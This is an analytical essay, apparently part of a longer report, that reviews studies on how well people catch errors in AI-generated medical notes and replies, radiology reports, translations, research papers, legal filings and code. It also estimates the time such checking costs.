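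Drafts would save time if doctors sent them without much checking, and an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests that many do. They gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
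- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four faulty drafts, and at least 13 missed each error. On average, the doctors caught the error in about a third of the faulty drafts, compared with a detection rate of roughly half in the experiments on AI-written code. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four must have edited each one and left the error in. A record that a doctor edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that the doctor checked it.

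Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Such trust can lead to automation bias, even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong rating.

Every doctor in Biro's experiment worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many errors the drafts added. A doctor who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed might have given the same outdated advice without AI. The missed blood clot is harder to excuse, because the patient's message described the warning signs. Doctors may also be less careful with a simulated inbox than with real patients.

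### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

An *ambient scribe* records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Checking should be relatively quick because the doctor heard the conversation. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) contrasts this with checking a summary of a document, where the editor must first read the whole document and may lose most of the time the summary saved.

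Two randomized trials found modest savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (interval 2% to 17%). With DAX, the time fell by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports a fall of 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds that may be due to the tool.

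Those averages include many visits where doctors didn't use the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits, so if all of the benefit came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar saving: doctors spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation when they used a scribe, a reduction of 28%. Documentation with a scribe therefore took about 72% as long as without one. That time includes any remaining writing as well as checking and correcting the draft, so the review ratio itself should be lower. But doctors chose when to use the scribe, and the study counted only time during the shift, so it would miss any notes they finished at home.

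Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger saving than Lukac's trial did. In their trial, 66 practitioners in Wisconsin started using Abridge's scribe in three waves, in random order. Their time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (interval 15 to 26 minutes), after the researchers removed a few implausible readings. The practitioners typically used the scribe for about 71% of their notes, which may partly explain the larger saving. Work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes a day, but that could be due to chance.

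A much larger study without random assignment, by Rotenstein and colleagues, found a similar benefit when it compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with several thousand who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Savings in real clinics have been much smaller than the 69% cut in documentation time that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found in simulated visits.

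### What doctors miss in the notes

These time savings don't show how many errors remained in the signed notes. Doctors in Lukac's trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and one mild safety incident was identified. Afshar and Baumann's team scored 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but the average could be that high even if a few notes were dangerous.

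In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, asked doctors to assess 356 AI-generated drafts of notes from their own visits. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and details misreported or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

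These are only the errors the doctors noticed, so the drafts may have contained more. They also don't show how carefully doctors check when nobody has asked them to look for errors. In a partly separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, doctors left 14.9% of the drafts unedited. If those drafts had serious errors at the same 5.3% rate, about eight in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because doctors presumably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones, or higher, because they can also miss errors in drafts they edit.

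In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial AI scribes write 565 notes from the same 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. AI models searched the notes for errors, and separate AI checks then tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one reported error survived these checks. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have taken place. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding.

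The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the AI checker more lenient instructions for confirming errors and kept everything else the same, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error. A doctor who checked some of the results upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, but also thought that nine suspected errors rejected by the strict process were genuine. By that doctor's standard, the true share is probably higher than 31.3%. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, which would have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those errors, the share falls to 24.8%.

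Doctors' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison of notes for the same visits, in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. If that comparison is fair, the rate was about 11 percentage points higher for AI notes, so blaming AI for the full 31% would nearly triple its apparent harm.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can see when a note lists a drug the patient has never heard of, but to notice that it leaves out breathlessness, the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it, possibly after seeing ten other people. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, want researchers to follow notes after doctors sign them, because other clinicians and AI tools may copy an error into later records. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is unclear how many errors get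 through when doctors save time this way.

### Errors planted in radiology reports

Gertz and colleagues (2024) planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 radiology reports (radiologists' written accounts of scans), according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*. The errors included missing or added text, spelling mistakes, and confusion between left and right. GPT-4 and six doctors then looked for them: two senior radiologists, two attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) and two residents (doctors still in training). The times below come from Diagnostic Imaging (2024).

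| Reader | Detection rate | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 89.3% | 51.1 seconds |
| Attending radiologists | 80.0% | 43.2 seconds |
| Residents | 80.0% | 66.6 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% | 3.5 seconds |

Radiologists did far better than the doctors in Biro's experiment or most code reviewers. They knew they were looking for errors, and the reports were short. Many of the errors were also visible in the text itself, such as when a report described the left lung and then drew a conclusion about the right one. Proofreading the text would not reveal that the radiologist had misread the scan.

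The senior radiologists found 14 more errors than the attendings and took about eight seconds longer per report. Over 200 reports, that is 26 extra minutes, or almost two minutes for each additional error, compared with the attendings' average of 72 seconds per error. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it fits the idea that the last few errors take the longest to find. Individual skill also mattered. One senior radiologist found 94.7% of the errors, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*.

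In a newer study, *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists took between 109 and 193 seconds per report, at least twice as long as Gertz's senior radiologists. The AI model Grok 3 took 12 seconds, and DeepSeek-R1 took 92. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, found that two models newer than GPT-4 missed clinically relevant errors when given no examples to learn from. GPT-4's strong result may therefore depend on which errors Gertz planted.

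In a busy hospital, the difference in human speed adds up to hours a day. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals handle over 100 reports a day. Checking 100 reports takes 85 minutes at 51 seconds each, but three to more than five hours at 109 to 193 seconds each. The same paper puts the error rate in such hospitals at up to 15–20%, while half of Gertz's reports contained errors. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of checking reports, radiologists may find a smaller share of the errors in everyday work than in Gertz's study.

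### Correcting machine translation

Translators call the correction of a machine's draft *post-editing*. Studies usually report how many more words people translate per hour, which makes the benefit sound larger than it is in time. If productivity rises by a share $g$, the share of time saved is

$$s = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports that post-editing raised productivity by 172%, so the share of time saved is $s$ = 1.72/2.72, or 63%. A text that took an hour to translate from scratch would take about 22 minutes to edit from a machine draft.

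Other studies found smaller savings. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested German banking and finance texts, and *DivEMT* (2022) compared drafts from a better and a weaker translation system in several languages, including Ukrainian.

| Translation | Seconds per word without a machine draft | Seconds per word when editing one | Editing time as a share of translation time |
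|---|---|---|---|
| German to French, banking | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| German to Italian, banking | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.92 |
| Into Ukrainian, better system | 7.5 | 4.9 | 0.65 |
| Into Ukrainian, weaker system | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.82 |

Every figure in the last column is below 1, so correcting a draft was faster than translating from scratch in all four cases. For Italian, the saving was so small that a slightly worse draft might have eliminated it.

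For Ukrainian, the better system saved about twice as much time as the weaker one, which shows how much draft quality matters. But small improvements to an already good system may save little more time. *DivEMT* notes that earlier research found this, whereas the systems it compared differed more in quality.

Even an excellent draft takes time to check, because the translator still has to read both the original and the translation. Editors may also change things that aren't wrong. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) slipped existing human translations in among the machine drafts. After editing, the human translations had a word-overlap score of 0.92 with their unedited versions, where 1 would mean identical wording, and the machine drafts scored 0.78. Some of the changes to the human translations may have corrected real mistakes, but others were probably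 matters of taste, and better AI can't eliminate the time spent on those.

The type of text also affects the saving. The banking translators always had a *translation memory*, a database of earlier human translations that suggests wording for similar sentences. When a bank's annual report repeats most of last year's sentences, a machine draft can save time only on the rest. Translators with repetitive texts would otherwise look faster than they were, so the researchers reduced each text's word count according to how much of it the memory covered. If 20% of a 1,000-word text matched exactly and another 10% matched at the 90% level, the covered share would be 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29, and the text would count as 710 words.

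The results also vary widely between people. In the Hindi study, one person was 7% less productive with machine drafts and another was 410% more productive. The study compares these figures with the share of drafts each person accepted unchanged. That share is important but ambiguous, because accepting a draft saves time whether the draft is correct or the translator missed an error.

Two experts scored the banking translators' work to see whether they had saved time by lowering quality. Overall impression was the same for French with and without machine drafts, at 4.50, and slightly higher for Italian with the drafts, at 4.88 against 4.75. The French translations made with drafts scored higher for style and lower for cohesion. These results suggest that the texts still read well, but they cover only four translations in each condition. The experts also scored qualities such as grammar, style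 and coherence, on which a fluent sentence with the wrong interest rate could do well, so the scores don't show how many mistranslations remained.

### Why editing can feel harder than the clock suggests

Researchers distinguish the time editing takes from the typing and mental effort it requires. A good draft removes much of the typing, which is slow but fairly easy. The translator still has to compare each sentence with the original, decide whether it is wrong or merely different from what they would have written, and resist rewriting it unnecessarily. An hour of editing may contain more decisions than an hour of translating, so a translator could finish sooner but feel more tired. This explanation is plausible, but the timing studies don't test it.

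AI drafts can also reduce doctors' effort without clearly saving them time. In Lukac's trial, doctors who used DAX did not clearly save time on notes, but their reported task load fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale compared with the control group. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern for AI-drafted replies, with inconsistent time savings but many clinicians who felt less burdened.

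## How many errors get past readers of papers, legal filings and office reports?

Readers of research papers, legal briefs and business reports often have only the document itself, whereas a doctor can compare a draft note with the visit it describes and a translator can compare a draft with the original. The best measurements of what such readers miss come from medical journals, which tested their own reviewers long before AI could write a paper. In *peer review*, researchers in the same field read a manuscript and advise the editor on whether to publish it.

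### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses (25%). Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number. One group thought the paper was an ordinary submission, and there was no significant difference between the groups, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low rate.

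In the same year, Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers with a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers didn't realise that the results didn't support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers who were sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. By comparison, code reviewers found about half of the defects in many experiments, and radiologists found at least 80% of the errors planted in short reports.

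Reviewers may have had a good reason to stop early, because three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper and listing the other six wouldn't change their advice. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning participants to treatments, which can ruin a trial. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

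*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training would improve peer review. Reviewers assessed a first paper, then one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third received nothing. They were sent a second paper two to three months after the training, and a third to test whether any benefit had lasted.

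| Training | Major errors found in second paper, out of nine | Major errors found in third paper, out of nine | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training raised the detection rate on the second paper from 24% to about a third. On the third paper the gap was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment for each group's initial performance. The untrained group had improved by almost 0.6 errors, perhaps because the third paper was easier or because they had had some practice.

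Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures appear to come from that third paper. Cochrane's interval for the difference (0.20 to 0.90) excludes zero, so whether the benefit lasted depends partly on the statistical method. Either way, training helped reviewers find about 0.5 more of the nine errors.

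Training had a more useful effect on reviewers' recommendations. Almost a quarter of untrained reviewers failed to recommend rejecting the second paper, compared with 8% of those who had studied at home. An editor who only needs to decide whether to publish might reasonably care more about the recommendation than about how many errors a reviewer lists.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and 109 without. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to produce, as Leike estimated for machine learning, the review ratio is about 0.002. Peer review therefore takes very little time compared with producing the paper, but at this detection rate a reviewer misses around 70% of the major errors. Three reviewers who each find 30% would together find about 66% if their misses were independent.

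### Invented references in research papers

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles, authors and dates. Unlike with most natural defects, researchers can count these after a reviewer has missed them, by checking whether each cited paper exists. They therefore offer a rare chance to estimate a detection rate in ordinary work.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles have always been impossible to match, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. They measured the rate of unmatched titles before people used language models and treated the later increase as invented references. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

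About 2,200 of the papers with unmatched references appeared first as *preprints* (papers posted online before journal review) and later in a journal. The journal versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references in those preprints. Journal review therefore caught at most 15% of them, since authors may have removed some without prompting. Journals could have caught a larger share overall if they rejected other papers because of invented references, as those papers wouldn't be in the sample.

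Volunteer or staff moderators at preprint sites also have to catch errors, with less time per paper. On arXiv, a large preprint site for mathematics, physics and computer science, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation. Moderators did reject a disproportionate share of the papers with invented references, presumably for other faults, since they weren't trying to audit references.

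Expert reviewers at AI conferences also missed invented references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found the references by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. About 1% of the scanned papers contained invented references. Ansari also reports more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, including some in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10.

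*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with invented references at six conferences on language processing, including accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

These counts are small partly because confirming that a reference is fake requires careful checking. For *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers manually checked 464 suspicious references from several venues and confirmed only 30 as fake. Many of the rest were presumably real works that were hard to find or were cited with badly garbled details, so treating every suspicious reference as fake would have raised many false alarms.

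### Is a reference hard to check, or did nobody check it?

A fabricated reference is easier to catch than a flaw in a trial's method, because looking up a title takes about a minute. Some references in NeurIPS papers should have made an attentive reader suspicious even without a lookup. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe.

Other faulty references look convincing. One gave a working link to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari rates this kind of error as very hard to detect because the link seems to confirm the reference. That is true for a reader who only glances at the reference list, but opening the link and comparing the two titles will usually reveal the error.

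However, checking every entry takes a long time for each fake found. The table uses the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025 and assumes one minute per lookup.

| Collection | Invented references | Lookups per invented reference | Time per invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 52 | 52 minutes |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 4.3 hours |
| PubMed Central (journal papers, mainly medical) | 0.27% | 370 | 6.2 hours |
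| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 476 | 7.9 hours |

A reviewer who has three hours for a paper could easily decide that looking up its references is a poor use of that time. But the check would add little to the conference's total reviewing time. The arXiv papers had an average of 30 references each, so one person could look up all of a paper's references in half an hour. If four reviewers already spend a total of 12 hours on the paper, that adds about 4%. The misses at NeurIPS therefore mainly show that nobody had the job of checking references, and are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do it.

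Authors could have checked the references more easily, since they are supposed to know the works they cite. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published much less than people who wrote comparable papers, about 62% less on arXiv. Inexperienced authors may use AI more, but they may also be less likely to notice that they have never heard of a supposedly important paper.

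Some authors seem either not to have read their own manuscripts or to have knowingly submitted them unfinished. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished or suspect content. One stated that all its values were simulated placeholders that should be replaced with real results. Another contained an instruction to replace predicted values with measurements before submission. Shah cautions that these statements don't establish that AI was involved or that anyone intended to mislead.

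A quick lookup may also become less reliable as invented references spread. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an early version of another paper, which contained the same invented entry. Someone who searches for such a title will find another paper citing it and may conclude that it exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so their estimate probably leaves out some of the most widely copied fakes.

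The lookup also doesn't establish whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. To check that, the reader has to find and understand the relevant passage, which might take ten minutes or an hour. None of these counts includes citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, later began a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It listed 121 decisions early on, according to beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and 712 by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, counts 2,334 in late November 2026.

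The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases can take time to reach the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. If they include every 2026 case in the database, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. The database had only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin would then have added about 230 older cases during 2026, increasing the pre-2026 total by a third. Similar additions could still raise the figures for the most recent quarters, and the drop from the first quarter to the third is only 19%.

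These numbers don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented cases courts and opposing lawyers missed. They caught 90% of the affected filings if they missed 260, but only 10% if they missed 21,000. Charlotin describes the database as tracking only decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated errors, not all fake citations.

Each entry records a failure by the person who filed the document. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know where to look up a decision, or that a chatbot can invent one. Lawyers have less excuse, because looking up cases is a routine part of their job.

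Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how eight filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm came to cite nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI said she believed that it was connected to her firm's legal database and checked its own citations, but it wasn't. Looking up any one of the cases would have exposed the problem within a minute.

A warning doesn't guarantee a better check. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had been caught citing fake cases, and that their corrected brief contained more of them. The lawyers knew by then what kind of error to look for, so they probably didn't look up every citation in the new version. The reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues also missed security flaws after a warning, but those flaws were harder to recognise.

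Courts also see errors that can't be caught by checking that a cited case exists. Charlotin separates fabricated cases from real ones that a filing misrepresents. In one British immigration case from November 2025, he counted one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around invented quotations in a brief but kept the false statements of law. To catch a misrepresentation, a reader has to open the decision, find the relevant part and compare it with the claim.

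If better models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the remaining errors will be the ones that take longest to check. The falling numbers in the database would then overstate the improvement, because judges and opponents are also more likely to overlook a misread case than an invented one.

### Office workers' estimates of their own checking

Office documents are rarely checked by an opponent or against a database, but some of their errors are still discovered. Ansari mentions invented citations in US government reports, which needed corrections, and in consulting work that led to a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars. For ordinary emails, summaries and reports, the available evidence comes from surveys and is mostly about time.

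Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 desk workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and the United Kingdom. The workers said that AI saved them 3.6 hours a week and that they spent 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing its output, which Foxit counts as a net loss of 14 minutes. Executives reported saving 4.6 hours and spending 4 hours 20 minutes on review, a net gain of 16 minutes.

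Foxit, which commissioned the survey from Sapio Research, sells PDF software and promotes better-integrated tools as the answer to the burden of checking. That interest is a reason to look closely at the subtraction, though it doesn't make the survey answers false.

The subtraction is valid only if people left out checking time when they estimated how much time AI saved them. Neither Foxit's announcement nor the web page for *The State of Document Intelligence Report* gives the wording of the question. Workers asked how much time AI saves might well have already subtracted the time they spend checking. If so, the net saving is 3.6 hours a week rather than a loss of 14 minutes.

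The difference is also small compared with the likely errors in people's memories. METR's developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. If Foxit's workers overestimated their weekly checking time by only 10%, the true figure would be about 3 hours 29 minutes, and the loss would become a small gain. In the same survey, 79% of the workers said they felt more productive with AI.

Even if Foxit's interpretation is right, checking doesn't necessarily take longer than producing. The time saved before checking is the time the work would have taken by hand minus the time spent getting a draft from the AI. If a worker spends 30 minutes a week writing prompts and saves 3.6 hours before checking, the work would have taken 4.1 hours by hand. Checking it takes 3 hours 50 minutes, so the review ratio is about 0.93. The worker loses time overall, even though checking is slightly quicker than writing.

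The survey doesn't measure how many errors people found by checking. A third of workers said they were highly confident in AI output, compared with 60% of executives, yet executives reported spending more hours checking it. The executives may have used AI for more work, or for documents where a mistake would do more harm.

### What experts check after a machine has checked the proof

Mathematics allows a much stronger kind of check. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

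As with proofs about code, people still have to make sure that the formal statement captures what they meant. Suppose someone proves that a program sorts any list, and defines "sorts" to mean only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this definition, and the checker will accept the proof. The definition also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

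Writing the right definition is much harder for Yang–Mills theory. Theories in which particles never interact can also meet some of the mathematical requirements for a quantum field theory, so the formal statement has to be specific enough to pick out the theory physicists mean. Experts also need to check whether the proof assumes anything that hasn't been established, and whether the checking software ran on the statement described in the announcement. This can take real effort, but how much depends mostly on the definitions and assumptions and much less on the length of the proof.

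Experts also judge matters other than logic, such as attribution. A correct proof can still mislead readers about who did what, and the Yang–Mills committee said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

The committee's speed is encouraging, but it measures elapsed time rather than hours worked. If all five members had worked full-time on the review from the release until the end of November, they would have spent about 25 person-weeks, or half a person-year. Even that would give a tiny review ratio, because mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for decades. Few documents would compare so favourably, because few can be written in a language that a machine can check.

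Most research calculations come without a formal proof, and experts judge them by comparing the answer with one they trust. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used this method on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers had at first been marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

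Those first marks were false alarms, which happened because the graders trusted an answer key written by experts. If there were only three such cases, the experts' solutions would have been wrong at least 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the model's final answers. Comparing two answers takes seconds, but someone must first spend up to a day producing the second one. If the answers disagree, someone also has to work out which is wrong, and the comparison misses any mistake that both answers share.

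## How much do AI reviewers reduce the human work and the misses?

Teams use AI models to review code in two ways. In the first, an AI comments on a pull request and a person reads the comments while reviewing the code. This may help the person find more defects, but it also gives them more to read. In the second, the AI's approval replaces a person's for at least some changes. This saves human time, but a defect that the AI misses enters the main code unless the tests catch it.

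### Reviewing with an AI's comments

The best experiment on the first arrangement used GPT-4, so it is now outdated as a test of AI, though people's habits have probably changed less. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. The problems ranged from duplicated code to a function that used base 8 where it needed base 16. Developers had no AI help in a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as the work of an AI.

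| Starting point | Planted problems found | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% (median) | 42 minutes | 37 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 56 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Complete list of planted problems | Usually 100% | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |

ChatGPT's review did not save developers time or help them find more of the planted problems. They reported more problems overall with it (11.8 per review, against 7.7 without it), but the additional ones were mostly minor. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and with 24 reviews per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest saving or increase.

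The developers seem to have searched less for themselves when they started with ChatGPT's review. These reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers without help found half of the problems. If developers with a review had also found half of what ChatGPT missed, they would have found about 71% in total. That estimate is probably too high, because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, but developers with a review actually found no more than those working alone. Their comments clustered around the lines ChatGPT had flagged, while developers without help commented on more varied lines. OpenAI's reviewers likewise caught no more bugs with CriticGPT's comments than CriticGPT did alone.

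Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code first and the AI's comments afterwards, but they didn't test this order. It should preserve the reviewer's own search for problems, but it can't save time.

The complete list roughly doubled the share of planted problems that people reported, but they took about 15 minutes longer on average. They couldn't know that the list was complete, so they still had to check each comment and look for other problems. A much better AI reviewer might have similar effects, preventing many misses without reducing the hours people spend on review.

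Newer evidence on time is mixed, and little of it comes from experiments. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports merge times more than 60% shorter with GPT assistance, but that is elapsed time, not time spent reviewing. An industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, cited by Yang and colleagues in the benchmark paper described below, found that pull requests took longer to close on average after automated review was introduced. For *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), Ramesh, Bose and colleagues asked nine developers at the telecoms company to try a review tool for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. The tool ran on small models that were already old.

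In the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up than people who didn't. Yet of those who answered the question about speed, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Each review may have become quicker while the number of reviews grew, or people may have misjudged how much time they saved.

Eighty-nine percent of respondents had done the extra work of checking whether AI comments on their pull requests were valid or relevant. Respondents also reported problems that occurred at least half the time: 54% saw AI reviews miss important issues, 28% found the feedback difficult or slow to verify, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

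Many AI comments lead to no change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that developers in the open-source projects it covers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. Someone therefore had to deal with about six AI suggestions for each one adopted. The unused suggestions were not all false alarms, since developers also ignore correct but unimportant ones.

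AI comments may still be worth reading because they often concern different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. Using it alongside human reviewers would have uncovered more problems but taken more review time, and replacing them with it would have missed most of the issues they raised.

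### Testing AI reviewers on real bugs

Current models are far better at finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called CRBugBench. A "lights-off" software factory is a project in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, and each task contains a bug that people eventually found.

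1. **Find bugs that people caught before merging.** The researchers searched old review discussions for comments that pointed out a problem and led to a change. An AI model removed comments about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs.
2. **Find bugs that people caught only afterwards.** For these, the researchers started with a later pull request that fixed a reported bug. The lines that the fix changed are usually the faulty ones, and the project's history shows which earlier pull request last touched them. An AI model then discarded cases where the earlier change had probably not introduced the bug.
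3. **Ask an agent for a review.** The agent receives the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and the proposed change. It can read other files and run the code, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings with the most serious first.
4. **Score the review.** Three AI models compare the findings with the known bug and vote on whether any of them describes it. The agent gets credit for a catch if a match appears among its first five findings.

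The researchers also manually checked a random sample of 40 of the bugs. They judged that 37 were real and that a reviewer could have detected them from the information available.

The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. A review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. The highest average of these two rates rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so the newest models may well do better.

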